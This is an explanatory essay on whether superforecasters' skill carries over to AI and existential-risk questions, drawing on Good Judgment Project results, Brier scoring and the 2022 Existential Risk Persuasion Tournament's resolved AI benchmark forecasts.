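# Do superforecasters' skills carry over to technology, AI and existential-risk questions?

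## Superforecasters and the question of transfer

Superforecasters are people whom researchers identified by their unusually high accuracy in forecasting tournaments about world politics. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that competed in a series of US government tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Its volunteers estimated the probability of events such as changes of leadership, treaties and military clashes, and most outcomes were known within a year. The best volunteers were markedly more accurate than the rest and remained so over time.

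Researchers and companies have since asked superforecasters how fast artificial intelligence will advance and how likely a global catastrophe is. Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, advised organisations caught off guard by AI to treat forecasting as a first line of defence, and expected superforecasters to give the most reliable answers, based on their record on geopolitical questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), of which Tetlock is president, asked superforecasters about human extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Such uses assume transfer, meaning that accuracy on one kind of question carries over to another. The assumption may be right, but the original tournaments did not test it.

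### The tournaments of 2011 to 2015

The Good Judgment Project grew out of doubt about experts. Between 1987 and 2003, Tetlock collected forecasts from people who studied politics for a living, and he published the results in 2005. He asked them for the probabilities of events up to five years ahead, such as a nonviolent end to apartheid or a coup that removed Gorbachev. According to Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the experts often struggled to beat simple actuarial models or even chance. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, adds that mechanically extrapolating the trend in each case beat all the humans. Tetlock did find that experts who combined many small ideas forecast better than those who applied one big theory to everything. This left open the possibility that some people forecast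 well for reasons other than their standing in a field.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid for a much larger test. Five university teams forecast the same events, each using methods of its own choosing. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, put the total at more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, the Good Judgment Project won so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year.

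A typical question, cited in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. Every question had a deadline and wording that left no room for argument about the outcome. Most closed between a month and a year after they opened, and Kokotajlo notes that IARPA picked questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The superforecasters' record therefore comes from short-term questions about events in real doubt, and includes few very unlikely events.

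To enter, volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political-knowledge tests. At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them into elite teams for the next year. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* puts the first group at 60 people. Selection continues in a looser form, with top performers on Good Judgment's public site able to qualify for the company's professional panel based on accuracy, quality and other factors, according to its *Who are the Superforecasters?*

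### Scoring and combining forecasts

IARPA judged forecasts by the Brier score. For each question, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

If a forecaster gives a 75% chance to an event that happens and a 20% chance to one that doesn't, the squared errors are (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 and (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04, and the score is their average, about 0.051. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some publications also add the squared error for the probability given to "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so the 75% forecast scores 0.125 instead of 0.0625. Percentage differences between scores are the same on both scales.

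The score rewards honesty because if the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p, the expected penalty for the misstatement is (p − q)², so shading a number up or down does not improve the expected score. The score also combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events given, for example, a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster who quotes the same long-run average for every question can be well calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling which events are more likely.

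Many questions about technology have a number or a date as the answer. For these, forecasters spread probability over a range of values instead of giving a single probability, usually by naming a few points in the range. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance that the best score on some test stays below 40, a 50% chance that it stays below 60, and a 95% chance that it stays below 85. The 50% point, 60, is that forecaster's median forecast.

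Researchers face a similar choice when they combine a group's forecasts. If five people put the chance of an event at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the mean is about 25% and the median is 10%. The median ignores how extreme the 90% forecast is, which protects against carelessness but also discards a forecast from someone who may know more than the others. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, describe means and medians as robust and hard to beat. Their winning method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the result away from 50%, so that a combined 70% might become 90%.

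### How large the advantage was, and how lasting

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report mean Brier scores of 0.189 for untrained people working alone, 0.136 for trained teams and 0.093 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' error was about half that of the untrained individuals. It was about a third lower than that of the trained teams, a fairer comparison because superforecasters also worked in teams.

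In 2015 Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were 60 days ahead at telling apart events that would and would not happen, the Hindustan Times reported in September 2026. Tetlock's book on the project, as quoted by Kokotajlo, reports instead that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Both comparisons show a large lead on forecasts made less than a year ahead.

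People who top a table by chance tend to fall back towards the average the next time, but Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. By Kokotajlo's account, roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters. This is strong evidence of skill, but the superforecasters worked in elite teams, so it is hard to separate the effect of selection from the effect of their surroundings.

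Effort is even harder to separate from talent. One participant, writing in the forum discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, attributed much of the gap to time spent, saying that the best performers checked the news and revised their forecasts often while others let theirs go out of date. If so, part of the advantage depends on being able to improve a forecast by revising it, which a one-off survey about the year 2100 does not allow.

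The best-known figure comes from Mellers and colleagues, who write that the project's methods let lay people forecast 30% more accurately than professional intelligence analysts. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the comparison was between the project's best method of combining forecasts and an apparently thinly traded prediction market among analysts, and part of the gap came from how the forecasts were combined.

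### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases judged similar, called the reference class. For example, from 1970 to 2007, the annual risk that terrorism would kill a given person in the United States was 1 in 3.5 million, a base rate that anyone can get by counting. The Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters to look at several reference classes before considering the particulars of the case.

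Choosing a reference class takes judgement. *Compromising improves forecasting* reproduces a 2011 question about whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012. A forecaster might look at how often heads of state leave office within a few months, how often sitting presidents lose elections, or how Congolese presidents have left power. Each gives a different starting point. For some events, no class fits well. Mellers and colleagues give the example of whether Russia will use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The Cuban Missile Crisis is a loose precedent, but circumstances in 1962 differed from those in 2023.

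### Three kinds of transfer

Superforecasters who did well on elections and border clashes may or may not do well on AI benchmarks or vaccine trials with equally near deadlines. To find out, researchers need to compare superforecasters' Brier scores with those of domain experts, and ideally of a mechanical rule such as "nothing will change", on the same questions. Scores from different subjects aren't comparable, because everyone scores well where outcomes are easy to foresee. A few dozen questions and a year or two of waiting can give a first answer, but it will be rough because the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated, and a single unexpected advance can spoil twenty forecasts at once.

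Hardly any forecasts made ten or twenty years ahead have been scored, so there is little evidence on whether superforecasters' skill extends to longer horizons. The first superforecasters got the title after the 2011–12 season, so no twenty-year forecast made by a superforecaster can come due before the 2030s. Kokotajlo judges geopolitical events to be somewhat predictable up to two years out and much less so at five, ten or twenty. For artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's main gaps. Researchers can score early milestones in the meantime, but a person may forecast the next twelve months correctly and still be wrong about the longer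 trend.

Waiting helps even less with **rare or unprecedented events**. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. The second forecast is too low by a factor of ten, but by the formula above the expected penalty for that error is (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081 per question. It would take around 2,000 independent questions for the average gap between the two forecasters' scores to reach twice its sampling error. Researchers could pool many unlikely events of different kinds and check whether about one in a hundred of the "1%" events occurs, but that would test calibration across the pool, not on any one catastrophe in it. Nobody could score forecasts of human extinction if it happened, and each year without it is weak evidence for choosing between small probabilities.

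When Mellers and colleagues rounded superforecasters' tournament probabilities to the nearest 10%, accuracy fell significantly, so the finer distinctions carried information. But distinguishing 62% from 70% is a different skill from distinguishing 1% from 0.1%, and the questions IARPA chose gave forecasters little opportunity to show the second skill.

Of the three kinds of transfer, only transfer to a new subject can be tested soon, but a forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 requires all three.

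### Why transfer might hold and why it might fail

The case for transfer is that superforecasters' accuracy seems to have come from general habits rather than specialist knowledge. Of the behaviours the project measured, how often people updated their beliefs best predicted accuracy, and that habit is not specific to politics. Superforecasters were not specialists either. The tournaments covered subjects from pandemics to bond yields, too many for anyone to master, and the top 2% included people from law, pharmacy, photography and mathematics who had to read up on each question quickly. Kokotajlo concedes that the data do not directly bear on advanced AI but thinks the practices look like general truth-finding skills.

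Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested part of this idea in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, using two surveys of laboratory reasoning tasks. On five problems that require Bayes' rule, such as working out the chance of cancer after a positive scan, between 34% and 78% of superforecasters got the right answer, depending on the problem, compared with 13% to 49% of regular forecasters and 5% to 44% of undergraduates. Superforecasters were best or tied for best on every task. The results support the idea that superforecasters are good with probability in general, but they are weaker evidence that this skill transfers to technology questions, because each puzzle supplied all the facts needed to solve it.

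The first reason transfer might fail is that forecasters may lack knowledge of the new subject. Political knowledge was one of the predictors of accuracy in the tournaments, and Mellers and colleagues illustrate why with a question on whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by September 2011. A newcomer who read that most members were in favour might expect a quick vote, unaware of how many ways there are to delay one at the UN. Questions about AI or pathogens have similar traps, and it is still disputed how much specialist knowledge helps forecasters avoid them. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a summary page that accompanies Kokotajlo's post, lists past performance "in the same broad domain" first among the things associated with success.

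Forecasters also can't learn from feedback on events decades away. Weather forecasters, bridge players and bookmakers are well calibrated in their own fields, where results come back quickly and clearly, and superforecasters had hundreds of resolved questions to learn from. The lack of apt base rates may matter most. The Good Judgment Project asked forecasters who had taken its training to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Kokotajlo reports that using comparison classes was the only principle that correlated significantly and positively with successful forecasts. Forecasters can't use that principle where no class fits, and a poor class can make them confident in a wrong forecast. Mellers and colleagues warn that when events follow power laws, a few extreme cases cause most of the damage, and the historical base rate can make the risk look deceptively low until one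 occurs.

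## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its resolved questions

Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, began planning the XPT in 2021 after finding no systematic survey of long-term risks to humanity. The tournament is best known for its estimates of the risk of human extinction, but it also included dozens of short-run questions about AI, energy, nuclear weapons and biology. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of these were known, allowing a direct comparison of superforecasters and domain experts on questions outside geopolitics.

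### Recruitment

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) approached people in universities, companies and think tanks who had worked on AI, climate change, biological risk or nuclear risk, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements, according to a passage from FRI's 2023 report quoted in a reader comment on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. FRI contacted many superforecasters personally and others through a forum they use. The organisers asked for at least three hours a week over three to four months and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

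The tournament had 169 participants. FRI has reported them both as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters, but a reader commenting on it cites 88 superforecasters for a single forecast. If that count is right, the second split is more likely. The difference is too small to affect any of the results below.

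The experts were an unusual sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often than the superforecasters (51% compared with 19%). Those who stayed were willing to spend months making forecasts, so they may have been better forecasters than their colleagues. They may also have been less busy with research at the frontier of their subject, which would tend to make their forecasts worse.

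### Stages and rewards

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. FRI then put them into teams, some made up only of superforecasters and others only of experts from all the fields, and asked them to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged superforecaster and expert teams, and the members debated and revised again. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could make further changes. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words by Karger's estimate.

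All participants answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, for several dates up to 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the total as 59 questions, whereas FRI now counts 172, probably because it counts each date or part of a question separately. For numerical questions, participants gave five percentiles of their probability distribution, from the 5th to the 95th.

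To reward accuracy on the short-run questions, FRI set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts as the Brier score does. A small payment in 2100 would motivate few people, so for the long-run questions FRI added reciprocal scoring, which pays participants for closely predicting the forecasts of superforecasters and experts.

Karger and his colleagues had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, who forecast short-run events in three groups of 500. One group had no incentive, another was paid for accuracy, and the third was paid for matching a set of superforecasters. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. The experiment supports reciprocal scoring where superforecasters are known to be accurate, but their accuracy on questions about extinction remains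 in doubt. FRI also asked tournament participants for their own unpaid estimates of the long-run risks, and its 2023 report relies mainly on those.

To encourage persuasion, FRI paid cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Even so, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other's views on the long-run risks in four months of discussion. Karger said that too few people had given both an early and a late forecast on the short-run questions for FRI to measure whether the groups converged there.

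### Scoring the first 38 questions

The 38 resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress, including benchmarks. Forecasts of hydrogen prices and forecasts of an event's probability have errors in different units, so FRI reported differences in accuracy in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average did better than about 84% of people.

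The main comparison is between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. For example, a climate specialist counts as a domain expert on hydrogen prices but not on an AI benchmark. This is the right comparison for judging the value of specialist knowledge, because an average over all experts on all questions would mostly measure how well people forecast subjects they do not study. But it leaves few experts on some questions. Karger said the tournament had only about ten nuclear specialists.

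According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists had nearly identical scores. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the better group would beat a random member of the worse one about 55% of the time.

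Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Participants had months of discussion, teammates to correct them and the prospect of a bonus, while the public answered a survey, so the gap shouldn't be credited entirely to talent or knowledge.

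The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. People err in different directions, so taking the median removes much of the error they do not share. On this evidence, an organisation would gain much more from combining several people's forecasts than from choosing which kind of person to ask.

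### No change and trend extrapolation

FRI also compared the participants with two mechanical rules that require no knowledge of the subject. The no-change forecast keeps the present value or state, and trend extrapolation continues the recent rate of change. If wind power supplied 20% of a country's electricity two years ago and supplies 24% today, the no-change forecast for two years from now is 24%, and the trend forecast is 28%.

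Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued. Both kinds of question favour the rules, but the results on unlikely events provide little evidence about skill.

Losing to a no-change forecast on a set of events that did not happen is weak evidence of poor judgement. If twenty independent events each have a true probability of 2%, there is about a two-thirds chance that none of them happens. A no-change forecast of 0% for every event then gets a perfect Brier score, and a forecaster who correctly says 2% each time scores worse. If one event does happen, the forecaster is barely ahead, with an average score of 0.048 against 0.050.

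Trend extrapolation is a more demanding test of the forecasters because they could have used it themselves. They could have looked up the recent figures, started from the trend, and departed from it only for a good reason. If their reasons were good on average, their forecasts should have been more accurate than the trend. Simple extrapolation also outperformed the humans in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts.

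The median forecast did better than individual participants. FRI found weak but positive evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend. Beating the no-change rule makes sense, since a median keeps the information participants shared about where things were heading and discards much of the noise. But a median can't correct a mistake that most participants make, and both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology.

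The rules also succeeded partly because the horizon was short. A quantity that changes slowly will usually stay close to its trend for two or three years, but over several decades the trend has much more time to change. The result supports showing forecasters the recent trend when they predict a technology's near future, but it gives little reason to trust that trend to 2100.

### Limits of the comparison

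The Forecasting Research Institute, announcing its September 2025 report on the 38 questions, described the overall result as parity between superforecasters and domain experts. The results differed somewhat by subject, with superforecasters further off on the AI benchmarks and experts further off on hydrogen and carbon capture. A year earlier, Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris that the results would probably be muddled, with each group ahead on some questions. The overall parity therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the institute asked and which resolved first, and a set with more AI questions might have put the experts ahead.

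When an event does not happen, forecasts of 5% and 1% both score close to perfect, and the lower one scores better whether or not it was more reasonable. Several questions like this will also bring two groups' overall scores closer together.

The two groups may still differ in skill, even though the measured difference was not statistically significant. With groups of 89 and 80 people, chance in who enrolled could produce a gap of up to about 0.3 standard deviations between equally skilled groups, according to a simple calculation that treats the questions as fixed. The small number of questions adds uncertainty, especially because forecasts on several AI questions could be wrong for the same reason. Comparisons that rest on a handful of specialists are weaker still. The data are compatible with a modest advantage for either group, but they make it unlikely that superforecasters had a large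 advantage over these experts on questions like these, as a reader of the Good Judgment Project's results might have expected them to have.

Discussion during the tournament may also have affected the forecasts. By the later stages, superforecasters and experts had read each other's arguments and worked in the same teams. FRI reported final forecasts for the short-run questions, so the experts' forecasts may reflect what superforecasters taught them about base rates, and the superforecasters' may draw on experts' technical knowledge. The failure to persuade anyone about extinction suggests that this influence was limited, but people may defer more readily on the price of hydrogen than on extinction. Scoring the forecasts participants made alone would be a fairer test of what each group knows.

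FRI stopped taking revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some questions stayed open for more than two years after that. Frequent updating was the behaviour that best predicted accuracy in the original tournaments, but XPT forecasters could not update after the cutoff. This restriction applied to everyone, but it may have reduced superforecasters' accuracy more than experts'. The results are therefore better evidence about one-off forecasts two or three years ahead than about what superforecasters can do when they follow a question until it closes. One-off forecasts are still worth testing because most surveys about AI and catastrophic risk collect them.

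Some participants criticized the tournament's format and the effort that others put in. In a comment on FRI's announcement of the 2023 report, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting for feedback, often for more than a week. By then the participant had forgotten the details, and many teammates' notes looked hastily written. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex subjects and would have preferred calls. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, whose account Scott Alexander quotes on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. Other participants complained online of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

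Careless answers would lower a group's average score, but they are unlikely to explain the whole result. The participants were still far more accurate than the public, and an occasional absurd number has little effect on the median. Alexander also points out that both groups made sensible use of the historical record where it was clear, for example on how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. On the quality of the debate, Karger replied that people in a later FRI project spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the arguments about AI risk and still hardly converged. His reply is a fair answer to the claim that more discussion would have produced agreement, but it does not show that more effort would have left short-run accuracy unchanged.

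The complaints about who counted as a superforecaster are potentially more serious. One participant wrote online that he believed he had been counted as a superforecaster although he was not one, and another suspected that the selection had been loose. FRI's definition, in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, requires a record in Good Judgment Project tournaments. A few anonymous recollections are weak evidence that FRI did not apply its own rule. McCluskey raised a similar doubt about the experts. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants. If he was right about the AI specialists in general, we can learn little from the tournament about how superforecasters compare with the people who build AI systems.

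## The tournament's four AI questions

Four of the tournament's resolved questions asked how well AI systems would do at mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Both superforecasters and experts expected slower progress than there was, but on all four questions the experts gave a higher probability to what happened. If McCluskey was right that the tournament had few machine-learning specialists, superforecasters should have had a good chance of matching the experts on AI.

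### The tests and their results

Three of the questions used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems. Participants forecast the best score any system would reach by a given date.

The MATH benchmark consists of problems from competitions for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. The system has to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya and Piper, 2023) reports that the best model scored about 7% when researchers introduced the test in January 2021. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, though Matthew Barnett notes in a comment on the article that they had one hour to solve 20 problems by hand.

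By the end of June 2022, as the XPT was starting, the best score on MATH was 50%. Almost all of the rise came from one paper, on a model called Minerva, which appeared on 29 June. The best published score before it was about 7%, and the paper mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%. Participants therefore knew of one enormous jump and had little other evidence about whether more would follow. Scores did rise much further, and *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, resolved at 69.6% for an intermediate date. Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question about the best score by January 2025, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8%.

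MMLU tests knowledge of many academic and professional subjects with multiple-choice questions, some from practice papers for university and graduate entrance exams. Random guessing scores about 25%. The best model scored 44% when the test appeared in September 2020 and 68% in June 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, less than five months after the XPT stopped taking forecasts. Ajeya and Piper give 89.8% as the expert level, the score of someone at the 95th percentile of human test-takers in every subject.

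QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about long passages. The best guide to its later scores is another Metaculus question, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022), which covered only the harder items and deducted points for wrong answers. It resolved at 69.7 in January 2025, well below the 80.6 that Metaculus forecasters expected. So forecasters did not always underestimate AI, even on these tests, although XPT participants did on their own QuALITY question.

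The fourth question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which high-school students write proofs for six very hard problems. No system had done so when Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* previewed the July 2025 contest. AI systems reached gold level that July.

AI systems have since come within a few points of the maximum score on most of these tests. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that every model failed problem 6, usually the hardest, at the 2025 Olympiad, and that several systems scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026. In January 2026, the blog's author had given AI about an 80% chance of solving that year's hardest problem. Scores on MATH and MMLU are also near the maximum, so these tests no longer distinguish well between the strongest systems.

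### Probabilities on an achieved score

XPT participants gave percentiles for the MATH score, so the probability they would have put on a result of 94.8% has to be estimated from those. The useful figure is the probability of 94.8% or higher, because the probability of any exact score is close to zero in everyone's forecast.

Suppose a forecaster's five percentiles for the best score on a test are 55, 64, 72, 80 and 92, and the best score turns out to be 86. That is halfway between the 75th percentile (80) and the 95th (92), so a straight line between them puts about 85% of the probability below 86. The forecaster therefore gave a score of 86 or above about a 15% chance. *AI forecasting two years in* plots forecasts for MATH and MMLU as cumulative curves, where the height of the curve at the actual result is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result no higher than that.

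The Forecasting Research Institute gives these probabilities for the four outcomes. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

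The averages are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Every figure is below 50%, so the middle of each group's range was too low on the three benchmarks and too late on the Olympiad.

The experts' benchmark forecasts were still respectable. Results should land in the top quarter of a well-calibrated forecaster's range one time in four, so giving a 25% chance to what happened doesn't show poor forecasting. Ajeya and Piper report a similar early assessment from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor who runs his own forecasting contests. He argued that machine-learning researchers in the XPT had done reasonably well on MATH and MMLU, while superforecasters had again underestimated progress. Neither group did well on the Olympiad.

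The smaller figures are less exact than they look. Participants gave no percentile below the 5th or above the 95th, so a probability of 2.3% depends partly on how an analyst extends the curve beyond the percentiles they gave. The true figure for superforecasters might as easily be 1% or 4%, which would greatly change the ratio in the last row.

The small number of AI specialists is a larger worry. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) counts only five AI experts on one of the tournament's long-run AI questions and nine on another. If the benchmark questions drew similar numbers, replacing two or three experts could have changed the group's figures substantially.

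### How strongly the results favour the experts

The experts gave Olympiad gold by July 2025 a probability 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with even odds on which group had the better picture of AI progress should move to odds of 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts, or a probability of about 79%.

If the four questions were independent, their ratios would multiply:

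(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

Odds of 65 to 1 would make it more than 98% likely that the experts understood the questions better. Those odds arise because the experts' forecasts imply about a 1 in 500 chance that all four outcomes would happen, while the superforecasters' imply about 1 in 32,000.

But the questions were not independent. Suppose a single surprise drove all four results, so that in any future where AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025, it also reaches the observed scores on the three benchmarks. The probability of all four is then the probability of the least likely one, Olympiad gold, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The ratio is again 3.7, the same as for the Olympiad question alone, so the other three questions add nothing to it.

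In an intermediate case, one surprise caused the results on the two mathematics tests and another caused those on MMLU and QuALITY. Counting only the less likely outcome in each pair gives 3.7 × 3.5, or about 13 to 1.

The lower end of this range seems more realistic, because participants' forecasts of what goes into AI systems were also low. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares them with estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch's range for the yearly growth in spending on training was 34% to 91%, compared with 6% to 11% for superforecasters and 6% to 20% for experts. Epoch's range for algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power a task needs, works out at a factor of about 1.6 to 4.5 a year. Superforecasters' range was 1.2 to 1.6, and experts' was 1.4 to 1.7.

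More spending and better algorithms raise scores in both mathematics and reading. A forecaster who expected little growth in spending and little improvement in algorithms would probably have been too low on all four questions. Scores on the different tests do not always rise together, as the sudden jump on MATH in 2022 shows, so the questions after the first probably added some information. Even so, a ratio between 4 to 1 and 13 to 1 is much easier to defend than 65 to 1.

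The calculation also wrongly treats "this score or higher" as a threshold fixed in advance, when the threshold is the result itself. A strict comparison would use the height of each group's probability curve at the actual score, which could give a larger or smaller ratio.

### What the Brier score does with the Olympiad

The Brier score barely registers the difference between the groups on the Olympiad. If we treat gold by July 2025 as a yes-or-no question, the penalties are:

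Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955

Domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835

Both groups scored much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received, and one scored slightly better than the other. The Brier score depends on the absolute difference between forecasts, here only 6.3 percentage points, and not on their ratio, even though one forecast was almost four times the other.

Another common rule, the logarithmic score, penalises a forecaster by −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what happened. On the Olympiad question the penalties are 3.77 for superforecasters and 2.45 for experts. The difference, 1.32, is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 3.7, so this rule preserves that ratio exactly. Its drawback is that giving 0% to something that then happens earns an infinite penalty, so one careless answer can make the average for a whole tournament infinite.

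If no AI system had won gold, the Brier penalties would have been about 0.0005 for superforecasters and 0.007 for experts, a difference of about 0.007. Because one did win, the experts' penalty was 0.12 lower than the superforecasters'. Two forecasts of the same event have equal expected penalties when the true probability is midway between them, here about 5.5%, so the experts' 8.6% was the better forecast if the true chance in 2022 was above that. One gold medal makes a chance above 5.5% more likely but does not prove it.

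### Why the overall scores were still level

The four AI questions make up about a tenth of the 38 that FRI scored. If the typical expert beat the typical superforecaster by half a standard deviation on each of the four, the average over all 38 would move by only 0.05 standard deviations. Superforecasters could cancel that by being 0.06 ahead on each of the other 34. The largest gap FRI found between any two groups was 0.18, so the two groups could have tied overall and still differed considerably on AI.

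The other questions brought the averages back together, because experts made larger errors on climate technology and nearly everyone scored well on the unlikely events. The overall tie therefore doesn't show whether AI specialists are better than superforecasters at forecasting AI. They may be, even if climate specialists are no better at forecasting climate technology.

Correlation makes a simple average harder to interpret. Suppose the difference between the groups' scores varies by the same amount on each of n questions, with a correlation of ρ between any two. Averaging the questions then reduces the noise only as much as averaging this many independent ones would:

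n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent questions. With a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to about 1.1. The average still counts them as four. If AI progress had stalled in 2023, superforecasters would probably have won all four, and the average would have counted one correct judgment four times.

Analysts can reduce the problem by treating the AI questions as one cluster, giving each subject a fixed weight and calculating the margin of error from clusters instead of single questions. For the same reason, we would have learned little about the two groups' relative skill from a dozen more benchmark questions in the XPT. We would have learned more from questions about other technologies, or about AI in a later period with different surprises.

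### What participants expected to slow AI down

Each team in the tournament summarized its members' arguments. Hadshar's post on AI timelines quotes these summaries on the questions about general AI, computing power and AI risk. On those questions, participants considered much the same obstacles that would have mattered for the four tests. The summaries rarely show whether a superforecaster or an expert raised a point, because whole teams wrote them and later teams mixed the two groups. The forecasts give a rough idea of which group found the obstacles more persuasive.

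The most common doubt was about scaling, the practice of improving AI by training larger models on more data with more computing power. Several teams thought scaling would run into limits that only a new breakthrough could remove. One team compared AI to earlier methods that had advanced quickly and then stalled, and pointed out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth. This makes it hard to tell during rapid growth when progress will slow. That is a sound objection to extending a trend for decades, but it gives no reason to expect a slowdown in the next two or three years.

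Teams also worried that AI would do well on single tasks without combining those abilities in one system, and that training data would run out. One team noted that most human behaviour has never been digitised. Data on mathematics and exam questions was less scarce, so the concern about data applied more to general AI than to MATH or MMLU, and a participant could have fully accepted it and still forecast high scores on those benchmarks.

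Forecasters also expected money to be a limit. One team cited an estimate that if spending on the largest training runs kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could afford. The team was right that this pace could not last, but growth could slow a great deal and still be much faster than the 6% to 11% a year that superforecasters expected.

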